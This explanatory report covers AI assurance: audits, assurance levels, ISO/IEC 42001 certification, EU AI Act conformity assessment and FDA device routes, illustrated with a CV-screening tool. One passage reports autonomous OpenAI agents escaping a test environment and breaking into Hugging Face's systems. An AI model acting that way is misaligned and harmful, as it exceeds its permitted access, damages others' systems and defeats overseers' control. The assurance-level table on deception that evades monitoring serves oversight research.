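The researchers trained the classifiers in the first two audits themselves, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to commercial products. But the first result is unsurprising, because a selection rate depends only on a tool's outputs. An employer that wants its impact ratio checked should negotiate for more applicant records before asking for the model's weights.

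The second result is a reason to be wary of demonstration accounts, since a vendor could connect the auditor to a better-behaved model than the one customers use. For the CV tool, the auditor can partly guard against this with little effort by resubmitting a few hundred CVs that the employer has already scored in normal use and checking that the scores match.

Companies have reason to limit auditors' access, since an auditor with the full model could leak it and training data may contain personal information. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried secure computing environments that hide each side's material from the other, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues.

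Auditors also miss things that insiders or users know. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that a company's own teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. The CV tool's auditor should therefore interview the recruiters as well as the vendor's engineers.

Outside investigators may get only limited access, even after a serious incident. When autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report.

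### Assurance levels for the largest developers

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an audit of a frontier developer could have found. Their cost estimates are rough and, they say, very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
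| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, logs, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly several million dollars a year |
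| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; independent teams, surprise inspections, hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable, AAL-2 would be by mid-year, and the top two levels needed more research. The OpenAI investigation examined one incident and was not a full audit, but it fell short of even AAL-1 in both time and access to the model.

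An AAL measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion. An AAL-3 audit could show with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, so a developer that advertises "audited at AAL-2" has not revealed the result. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in it. Its lists of what audits at each level cannot detect are still unusually frank, and auditors of ordinary software could publish similar lists.

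### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord that promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the next day that the accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

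The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same January date, which is a softer commitment than the others.

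These deadlines are for hiring an auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published list of commitments also does not specify what the auditors may see, what criteria they will use, or whether anyone outside the company will read their reports.

The schedule is also awkward because the auditors may arrive a month before the standards, which the companies will write themselves. An auditor that helps write them will later have to judge its own advice. The accord could still lead to serious audits if the contracts are good, so the contract terms will matter more than whether the companies meet the December deadline.

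### How ISO/IEC 42001 certification works

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. Certification is voluntary.

The vendor first decides the scope of the certification, and the certificate states that scope. Suppose the vendor sells both the CV tool and a program that schedules interviews. If the scope covers only the scheduling program, the vendor can truthfully call itself certified, but the certificate has no bearing on the CV tool.

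Next the vendor assesses its risks and selects controls. Annex A of the standard lists 38 reference controls, covering areas such as impact assessment, data quality, testing and information for customers. The vendor can leave some out and add its own, but must justify its choices in a statement of applicability. Two certified vendors may have quite different controls, so the employer should ask to see this statement as well as the certificate.

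The certification body then audits the vendor in two stages under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. In stage one, the auditors read the documents and judge whether the vendor is ready. In stage two, they interview staff and sample records to check whether the vendor does what its documents describe. They record each unmet requirement as a nonconformity. The vendor must correct major nonconformities before it can get a certificate, and needs an acceptable plan for correcting minor ones. Someone at the certification body who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.

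Suppose the vendor's procedures require a bias test before every release and a recorded decision by a manager. In stage two, the auditors find that the vendor released version 3.3 without the test, and they raise a nonconformity. The vendor runs the test and gets an impact ratio of 0.76. A manager reviews the figure, records that the company accepts it for now, and orders an investigation of career gaps. The vendor also changes its release software so that nobody can skip the test again. The auditors can then close the nonconformity and the vendor can get its certificate, although the tool still selects women as rarely as before.

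The result would be different if the vendor's procedures forbade releases with a ratio below 0.8, because the auditors would have to ask why it had released version 3.3. How demanding a certificate is therefore depends on the targets the vendor sets for itself, within the limits of the standard. A vendor with an excellent tool but no records would fail.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that the certificate does not attest that any particular system is "safe, lawful or fair". *CEDAR-42001* (2026) makes the same point about physical systems controlled by AI, such as self-driving cars. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that certification does not automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI Act. The EU is preparing its own quality-management standard, EN 18286.

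A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). Surveillance audits are shorter than full audits and cover only part of the management system. The vendor needs a full recertification audit before the certificate expires. A vendor that updates its model every month will release about 36 versions in those three years, and the auditors may look at the records for only a few. But the certificate gives some evidence that the vendor will test future versions, which a single bias test cannot provide.

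### Who certifies the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001, including rules on auditor competence. The competence rules matter because an auditor who has spent 20 years checking factory records may not notice that a vendor tested its model on its training data. ISO/IEC 17021-1 itself bars a certification body from advising clients on the management systems it certifies.

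A certification body can show that it follows such rules by getting accredited. In September 2025, UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, reported that seven certification bodies were close to accreditation for 42001 and another 12 were applying. The standard had come out in December 2023, so for well over a year a British company could have bought a 42001 certificate from a certifier that UKAS had not yet accredited for that standard. Another country's accreditation body may have accredited the certifier, or nobody may have, so a buyer should ask who did. Buyers can look up accredited certifiers on CertCheck, UKAS's public search service.

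### A real certificate: Suprema

In July 2026, the South Korean company Suprema, which makes fingerprint and face-recognition systems for doors, obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The certification covers the AI in Suprema's BioStation and BioEntry devices and its BioStar platform (Lagonsin, 2026, *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*). An accredited outside body examined the company's policies, accountability, risk controls and oversight.

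Suprema's chief executive, Hanchul Kim, said customers need to know that the AI is "not only accurate, it is also governed responsibly and verified independently". The certificate supports his claim about governance, but it does not establish how often a terminal opens the door to the wrong person, or whether it makes more mistakes with people who have darker skin. A hospital that wants to know this should ask for test results broken down by demographic group. Lagonsin also notes that the certification is not regulatory approval, though buyers may count it as evidence.

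The scope is the most useful detail because it names product lines. A customer with one of these devices knows that the audit covered how the device's AI is managed, which would be unclear if the scope were just "AI development".

### Schemes that assess the system itself

TRUSTED AI is an Austrian certification scheme for individual AI systems. TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, developed it with a software research centre in Hagenberg and the Johannes Kepler University in Linz, and the three jointly own a company called TRUSTIFAI. According to their press release, APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), the criteria cover technical performance, robustness, reliability, secure software development, data protection and responsible use. The scheme mainly assesses whether a system demonstrates the quality needed for a defined area of use.

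The process starts with an initial assessment and a gap analysis, which identifies what the system still lacks. Technical inspections follow, and TÜV Austria issues the final certification. TRUSTIFAI also offers to help companies prepare, so a buyer should ask how TÜV Austria keeps that help separate from its certifiers' decisions.

Such a scheme could answer the employer's real question if the requirement and the sample are good enough. Suppose the CV tool must advance at least 65 per cent of qualified applicants, and it advances 70 per cent in a test. If the test included 150 qualified people, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 63 per cent, so the certifier has not demonstrated that the tool meets the requirement. With 600 people, the lowest plausible rate rises to 66 per cent and the tool passes.

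The professional association IEEE runs another scheme, CertifAIEd, and also trains and certifies individual assessors. CertifAIEd assesses the ethics of an AI system under four headings: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. These headings put less weight than TRUSTED AI does on whether a product works well. A CV tool could have transparent methods, treat men and women equally and protect their data, but still choose poor candidates.

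Companies can also have a system examined without seeking certification. The standards body BSI tests algorithms and datasets to verify that a system performs as intended. The Fraunhofer institutes in Germany publish an assessment catalogue, a detailed questionnaire for examining a system's properties step by step. A vendor can complete the questionnaire itself, but the result is a first-party assessment.

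Model updates are a bigger problem for these schemes than for ISO/IEC 42001, because a test result describes only the version tested, while a management certificate remains relevant after an update as long as the vendor follows its procedures. Buyers of a certified system should ask for the scheme's written rule on updates and the version number on the certificate.

Brundage and colleagues suggest "live certification", in which the certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the changes that require a new review. When one of these changes occurs, the certifier flags or downgrades the certificate until somebody has checked the new version. They acknowledge that nobody yet agrees on how large a change should trigger a review. For the CV tool, a workable rule might require the vendor to run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 stored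 CVs, with the certificate lapsing if more than 20 outcomes change or the impact ratio falls by more than 0.03.

### The UK's three options

Buyers also need a way to tell good auditors from bad ones. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and says the quality of their services is unclear. Training certificates for auditors exist, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issues them. The roadmap compares three remedies.

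| Option | What it would show | Main difficulty | The government's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or register people | This auditor has the right skills | No agreed set of skills or route into the job | Most promising in the near term, but an immediate regulated body and professional standard may be premature |
| Certify assurance processes | This firm's method for, say, bias audits is sound | Slow and expensive; good practice is still changing | The market is not mature enough |
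| Accredit firms | This firm is competent and impartial | Few standards to accredit against | Limited for now; accredited management-system certification may be the most feasible form |

The government gave a group of professional and standards organisations the job of writing a voluntary code of ethics and a list of skills, and left a certification or registration scheme for later. It excluded the certification of AI products from the roadmap. Each of the three marks would therefore show only that the person or firm who examined the CV tool was competent to do so, not that the tool works.

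Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts, who broadly agreed that auditors need technical and legal knowledge and experience in risk management. They disagreed about who should certify auditors, and some doubted that certification would improve audits. The sample is too small to represent the industry, but the disagreement supports the government's decision not to create a regulated profession immediately.

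The government's caution about certifying processes is less convincing for narrow tasks. It fears that certification would suggest a consensus that does not exist, and notes that cybersecurity certification under the Common Criteria scheme took six months to a year on average. These concerns are a good reason not to certify a method for judging whether an AI system is "trustworthy". But some rules for bias audits are already uncontroversial, such as reporting the number of people in each group. A certified process that banned invented scores would have ruled out the New York audits that relied on random numbers.

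### Whether certification deserves trust

One reason to use outside assurance is that much of the evidence about a system consists of trade secrets, personal data or security details that a company cannot publish, so the public has to rely on somebody who is allowed to see it. Outside assurance can also save money. If 50 employers each spent £20,000 on auditing the same CV vendor, they would spend £1 million in total to learn much the same thing. One good certificate could serve them all, and would also help small employers that cannot afford any audit.

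But weak requirements do more damage when many buyers rely on the certificate. The UK government cites research by the World Privacy Forum suggesting that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Some professionals interviewed by Groves and colleagues felt that standards often limit what an assessor examines. Companies also learn to meet the measure instead of its purpose. If a scheme requires a ratio of 0.8 at the median score, a vendor can adjust its tool to pass at that score and still reject too many women at the cut-offs that employers use.

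Certifiers, like auditors, have a conflict of interest when the companies they assess pay them. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing its accounts in 2000 and $27 million for other services, then collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year. The United States responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. AI auditors have no equivalent oversight, so a lenient one risks little beyond its reputation, and only if someone discovers the leniency. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, as well as research into ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the audited company.

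Limited access adds to both problems, because even an honest auditor with a good standard cannot report what it could not see. A certificate or audit report is therefore more trustworthy if it states the requirement, the version and the access the assessor had. A vendor that withholds these details from a paying customer is asking the customer to trust its reputation, even if it has a certificate.

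The CV vendor's customers could avoid some of these problems by acting together. If ten employers each contributed £5,000, they could choose an auditor, set the criteria and make the vendor's cooperation a condition of renewing their contracts. In ISO/IEC terms this would be a second-party audit, because it serves the buyers' interests. The vendor could reasonably object if the buyers demanded too much, but the auditor would have no reason to please the vendor. Pooling the ten employers' records would also provide enough applicants to test smaller groups, though the auditor would still need to report each employer's result separately.

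## Legal conformity assessment and regulatory approval

The CV vendor can sell its tool today without an audit or a certificate, because both are voluntary. From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require a conformity assessment before a provider puts a new recruitment tool on the market. The vendor will carry out that assessment itself and won't need certification from an outside body or approval from an authority.

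By contrast, a US federal agency must authorize most AI products for medical diagnosis before they go on sale.

### Why the CV tool is high-risk

The Act's heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include recruitment tasks such as filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's sales material as well as its instructions. A vendor that advertises its software for shortlisting candidates therefore cannot avoid these duties by writing "not for recruitment decisions" in the manual.

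Article 6 of the EU AI Act exempts listed systems from high-risk classification if they pose no significant risk, such as a program that only converts CVs to a single file format. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, such as a tool that scores job applicants from their CVs. Providers decide whether their systems qualify, but they must document their reasons and register the system. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes draft Commission guidelines on classification, which also cover human oversight and systems that work together.

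An employer can become a provider without meaning to. If its recruiters stop using the CV tool and tell a general-purpose chatbot to score applications, the employer has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25, it then takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The chatbot's supplier must provide documents, information about known limitations and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. Employers should check the terms of use for this restriction before they experiment.

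### When the duties begin

The European Union's 2026 amending regulation set 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The exemption for systems already on sale depends on when the first unit of a type and model reached the EU market. If a vendor sells version 3.2 to one employer before December 2027, it can still sell that version to new customers in 2029 without a conformity assessment. The rule makes sense for a lift or a scanner, but it gives a software vendor a reason to call every update minor, since a significant design change ends the exemption. Buyers in 2028 should therefore ask whether the vendor has assessed the tool or is relying on the exemption.

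### Technical documentation and quality management

Article 11 requires the vendor to write the technical documentation before putting the tool on the market. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, and the folder from the invented example covers only part of that list.

| Annex IV requires | Already in the folder | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A general description, with versions and instructions for use | Model card | How the tool connects to other software; instructions for recruiters |
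| Development, data and testing | Datasheet, some test results | Reasons for the main design choices; test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed |
| Limits, accuracy for particular groups, human oversight | Model card, bias review, explainability review | What recruiters must be able to check and override |
| Why the performance metrics are appropriate | Nothing | A defence of "agreement with recruiters" as a measure |
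| Risk management | Nothing from the vendor | The vendor's own analysis, since the employer's impact assessment covers only one customer |
| Changes over the system's life | Nothing | A record of versions and planned updates |
| Standards applied, or the alternatives used | Nothing | A list or an explanation |
| The declaration of conformity and a plan for monitoring after sale | Nothing | Both |

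The vendor must keep this file for ten years and give it to the authorities on request. It must give the employer instructions for use that state the tool's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups, but it does not have to show customers the whole file. Small and mid-sized companies will be able to use a shorter form that the Commission has to produce.

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for designing, testing and monitoring high-risk systems. Its 13 elements include a strategy for complying with the Act, data management, and procedures for reporting serious incidents. A small company can have a simpler system than a large one, provided that the level of protection is the same.

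### The vendor's assessment, declaration and CE marking

Article 43 requires vendors of recruitment tools to follow the internal control procedure in Annex VI. The vendor verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, then examines the technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. The vendor also checks that the design process and the monitoring plan match the documentation.

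One company does what conformity assessment calls selection, determination, review and decision. Annex VI does not require the reviewers to be independent of the engineers who built the tool.

The requirements leave much to the vendor's judgement. The Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no percentage. It also requires providers to look for and address bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but sets no impact ratio. A vendor that measures an impact ratio of 0.76 has to correct the problem or explain in its file why the remaining risk is acceptable, and an authority may later disagree with that explanation.

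If the vendor concludes that the tool complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity. The declaration identifies the system, states that it meets the Act, lists any harmonised standards the vendor relied on, names the signatory, and states that the vendor issues it on its sole responsibility. It adds the attestation that the folder lacked, although a first-party one.

The vendor then adds the CE marking itself, although many buyers take it for a European seal of approval. For software, the marking can be digital. If a notified body took part in the AI Act assessment, its identification number follows the letters "CE". A CV-screening tool will have no such number. Many other EU laws also use CE marking, so the mark on a face-recognition terminal may refer to its electrical safety or its radio. The declaration of conformity shows which laws the vendor claims the product meets.

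Finally, the vendor registers itself and the tool in an EU database. The entry for a recruitment tool is public and includes the declaration and the instructions for use, so applicants and trade unions can read them. Nobody has to approve the entry before sales begin, so "registered with the EU" means only that the vendor submitted the required information.

The authorities' main powers apply after the tool is on the market. A market surveillance authority can demand the file, test the tool, and order the vendor to correct or withdraw it. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documentation through that authority if they need it for their work. A rejected applicant's complaint to an equality body could therefore lead to the first independent reading of the file.

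A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the vendor's original file describes yearly retraining and the tests each new version must pass, the vendor can retrain the tool without a new assessment. Extending the tool to lorry drivers would require a new assessment, because the file covers office jobs.

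The *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, explains the procedure in more detail. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) goes through it step by step but predates the 2026 amendments. Readers can compare it with Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change to the Act's text.

### Where an outside body takes part

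| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote face identification, biometric categorisation or emotion recognition | The provider or a notified body, depending on the standards used | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

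*Article 43*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets biometric providers choose how they are assessed only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the Commission's substitute for them. They can then use internal control, like the CV vendor, or go to a notified body under Annex VII. If the standards don't exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body. Most of the standards are unfinished, so biometric companies cannot yet count on assessing themselves.

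Under Annex VII, the notified body audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation for the individual product. It can ask for the training data and for further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must run adequate tests itself (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026, *EN 18286*, slides for the British standards body BSI). If the assessment is positive, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for biometric systems, with periodic audits during that time. For police and immigration uses, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

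The CV vendor could not follow this route. The 2026 regulation lists codes for the kinds of AI that notified bodies can assess, and the only Annex III uses on the list are biometric. A vendor that advertises an "AI Act certificate from a notified body" for a recruitment tool is therefore mistaken or dishonest, though it may have a genuine certificate of another kind, such as one for its management system.

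AI in a regulated product is assessed through the procedure that the product's own law requires. Under the amended Article 43(3) of the AI Act, a company that makes diagnostic software goes through its usual medical device assessment, which also covers the Act's requirements. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. A manufacturer that adds AI keeps this option only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the system.

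Notified bodies that already assess such products can include the AI requirements in their assessments for now, under certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for these products begin.

### Harmonised standards and EN 18286

The Act's requirements are general, and harmonised standards are supposed to turn them into instructions an engineer can follow. The Commission requests a standard, and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC write it. As the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, it then reviews the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Publication legally obliges authorities to presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

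European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes slow progress on standards for high-risk AI. The Commission requested them in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and another that August. By October 2026 they had published one standard, EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, they adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Official Journal cited it on 14 October.

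Annex ZA of a harmonised standard matches the standard's clauses to articles of the law to show how far the presumption of conformity extends. In CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft released for comment, the annex covers the 13 elements of Article 17, the basic duty to write technical documentation, and monitoring after sale under Article 72. For example, it matches clause 9.5 to the duty to report serious incidents. Risk management is covered only if the provider's risk management system also complies with Article 9. The final annex differs from the draft, so providers should work from the published standard.

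A vendor that follows EN 18286 can therefore presume that its management system complies, but that presumption does not cover the tool's training data, its accuracy or how recruiters oversee it. Separate standards for those subjects are still in development. Standards are voluntary, so the vendor can comply without them, but it will have to explain its own methods in the file and defend them if an authority objects.

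ISO/IEC 42001 does not give the same presumption, because the Official Journal has not cited it for the AI Act. The standard also differs in substance, as Naderi and colleagues describe.

| Article 17 requires | ISO/IEC 42001 provides |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing |
| Design, verification and validation for each AI system | Requirements for processes, with controls the company can select |
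| Data management procedures | Controls the company can select |
| Monitoring of each system after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing |

BSI sells certification and training for AI management systems, so it gains if companies believe they need another standard. But CEN and CENELEC's draft supports much of the comparison. A table in the draft lists no ISO/IEC 42001 counterpart for the clauses on compliance strategy and on operation and control, and the draft defines "quality" as fulfilling regulatory requirements. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor asks whether the company manages AI responsibly, while an EN 18286 auditor asks whether the company's procedures will make each of its AI systems comply with the law. Naderi and colleagues find that the two standards overlap heavily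 in leadership, planning and record-keeping, so a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has already done part of the work for EN 18286.

Providers do not need a certificate to benefit from EN 18286. The presumption of conformity comes from following the standard, and a certificate is only evidence that someone checked whether they did. Certifiers do not always make this clear. BSI, for example, claims on one slide that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system must undergo third-party assessment. This is wrong for the CV vendor. It is also wrong for the employer, because the Act does not require deployers to undergo conformity assessment.

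These standards will largely determine what the Act means in practice, but outsiders have had difficulty following their development. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about the work of the organisations that draft the standards.

### The FDA's three routes

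In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease. Companies use one of three main routes to market, depending on the risk and whether a similar device exists.

| Route | Used for | What the company must show | The FDA's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble one already legally on sale | The device is "substantially equivalent" to the existing one | Cleared |
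| De Novo classification | Low- or moderate-risk devices with nothing similar on sale | General rules, and any special ones for this type of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Granted |
| Premarket approval | The highest-risk devices | Valid scientific evidence, normally from clinical studies, gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Approved |

All three are approvals in the general sense, because each ends with permission to market a device for a stated use, but the FDA reserves the word "approval" for the third. Under its rules, a company that suggests a 510(k) clearance amounts to official approval has misbranded its device, which is an offence. Journalists and researchers often confuse the terms, so "FDA-approved AI" in a headline usually means that the device was cleared.

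An applicant for FDA 510(k) clearance picks an earlier device, called the predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the applicant must also show that the difference raises no new kinds of safety question and that the new device is at least as safe and effective. For software that reads X-rays, this often means testing it on stored images whose diagnoses doctors have already established. FDA staff review the results but don't normally test the software themselves. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, so a product can be several comparisons away from any clinical trial.

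The De Novo route produced one of the best-known AI authorisations, for IDx-DR in 2018. The program examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of 900 people at ten primary care sites. The program correctly identified 87.2 per cent of patients with the disease and 90.7 per cent of those without it, against minimum targets, set in advance, of 85 and 82.5 per cent. The confidence interval for the first figure began at 81.8 per cent, so the program would have missed that target if the whole interval had been required to be above 85.

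Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, later products can use the device as a predicate. Those products must follow the special rules the FDA wrote for that type of device, which can require particular kinds of testing.

### Model cards and planned updates in FDA submissions

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software suggests a model card as one way to present information to users and includes an example. A company can put the card in the device's labelling and in the public summary of its 510(k) submission. FDA reviewers then read it alongside the test reports, risk analysis and software documentation. The card is stronger evidence there than in the CV vendor's folder, because a company that misstates its results to the FDA can face penalties and lose its authorisation. But the FDA bases its authorisation on the whole submission, and a model card in the FDA's format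 is not evidence that the agency has seen it.

A significant change to a device generally needs a new submission, which used to make updates awkward. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 divides these plans into three parts: the changes the company intends to make, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The guidance calls the last part an "impact assessment", but it has little in common with the impact assessments that public bodies and employers write.

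Suppose a company makes software that detects collapsed lungs and wants to retrain it for a new brand of X-ray machine. Its plan could require each new version to find at least 90 per cent of cases in a fixed set of 1,000 images, and to do no worse than the old version for women or older patients. Under the plan, the company can release only versions that pass these tests, and it doesn't need to ask the FDA again before releasing them. Changes outside the plan need the usual regulatory review.

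The CV vendor's yearly retraining plan under the AI Act works in much the same way, except that nobody outside the company has to agree to the tests, so the vendor could set a pass mark that every version will meet.

### How much evidence cleared devices had

Researchers have mostly studied the summaries that the FDA publishes for each device. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, examined 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the summaries described only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the test began. None of the 54 devices that the researchers classed as high-risk had a prospective study. The summaries for 59 devices did not give the number of patients or images, and the median for the other 71 was 300. Only 17 summaries reported that results for different demographic groups had been considered.

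A test on 300 images can be less informative than it sounds. If 60 of the images show a disease and the software detects it in 54 of those, it has found 90 per cent of cases, but its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 82 per cent.

Later studies cover more devices and find similar gaps. In *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) reviewed 692 devices. Only 3.6 per cent of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6 per cent did not give their ages. In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) also searched for published research. They found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 devices (43 per cent), and randomised trials for only 22.

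These numbers are based only on public information. Companies also send the FDA confidential material, so reviewers may have had substantial evidence even when the public summary is short. Not every device needs a randomised trial, either. Software that measures the volume of an organ, for example, can be compared directly with a careful manual measurement. But hospitals have to choose between products using the public information, and for many devices they cannot find out whether anyone tested them on patients like their own.

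*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) reports that 60 of 950 authorised AI devices had been involved in 182 recalls, about 43 per cent of which came within a year of authorisation. Recalls range from software corrections to withdrawals, so a recalled device is not necessarily dangerous. The early timing suggests that more testing before sale could have found some of the faults.

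### Certified health software that has to display model information

A hospital's electronic records system may include AI that predicts, for instance, which patients will develop sepsis. A rule published in January 2024 by the US health department's technology office required vendors to provide information about such models to get their records software certified. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to avoid lower payments under some federal programmes, so the large vendors seek it.

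Since 1 January 2025, certified software with these predictive functions has had to let users see 31 items of information about each model the developer supplies. They include the model's purpose, the data behind it, its known risks, and how the developer tested it for validity and fairness. Commentators call this a model card requirement. Authorised certification bodies check that the software can display the information, but they do not judge the quality of the sepsis predictions. Software can therefore stay certified even if the information shows that the developer never tested the model on outside data.

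In December 2025, the department proposed removing the model information requirement as part of a wider plan to drop more than half of its certification criteria. It argued that the programme had become too burdensome. The requirement still applies unless the department has since made the removal final. Without the requirement, vendors could supply the information voluntarily, and hospitals could ask for it in their contracts.

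### Self-assessment against third-party assessment

In the AI Act's recitals, the EU legislators wrote that they limited outside assessment because product certifiers had little experience with the risks of systems such as recruitment software. They thought it right to rely on providers "at least in an initial phase". This is reasonable, since a certifier that does not understand selection rates would add expense but little benefit. The argument applies only while certifiers lack that experience, and the Act lets the Commission extend third-party assessment to recruitment and other listed uses later.

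Cost is a weaker reason. In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that verification would cost €3,000 to €7,500 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 2 to 4 per cent of its value. The estimate predates the final requirements and may be too low. Frequent updates would raise the cost, unless the certifier accepted a plan for future changes, like the plans the FDA authorises. Delay could matter more than the fee if hundreds of vendors had to wait for a few qualified bodies.

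The main objection to self-assessment is that the vendor gains from a favourable result and may never have to defend it. The maximum fine for most breaches of a provider's duties is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and mid-sized ones. A small vendor with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks a fine of at most €300,000. If it thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of being fined the maximum, its expected fine is €6,000, about the price of an outside check. The threat of having to withdraw the product is a stronger deterrent, but only if authorities inspect often enough for vendors to worry about it.

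Third-party assessment can also fail. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland audited its quality management system under EU medical device law. The French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to inspect devices or make unannounced visits, though it had to be vigilant if it saw signs of a problem. The certifier had looked mainly at procedures and documents. An AI auditor who does the same and never runs the CV tool could also miss a serious fault.

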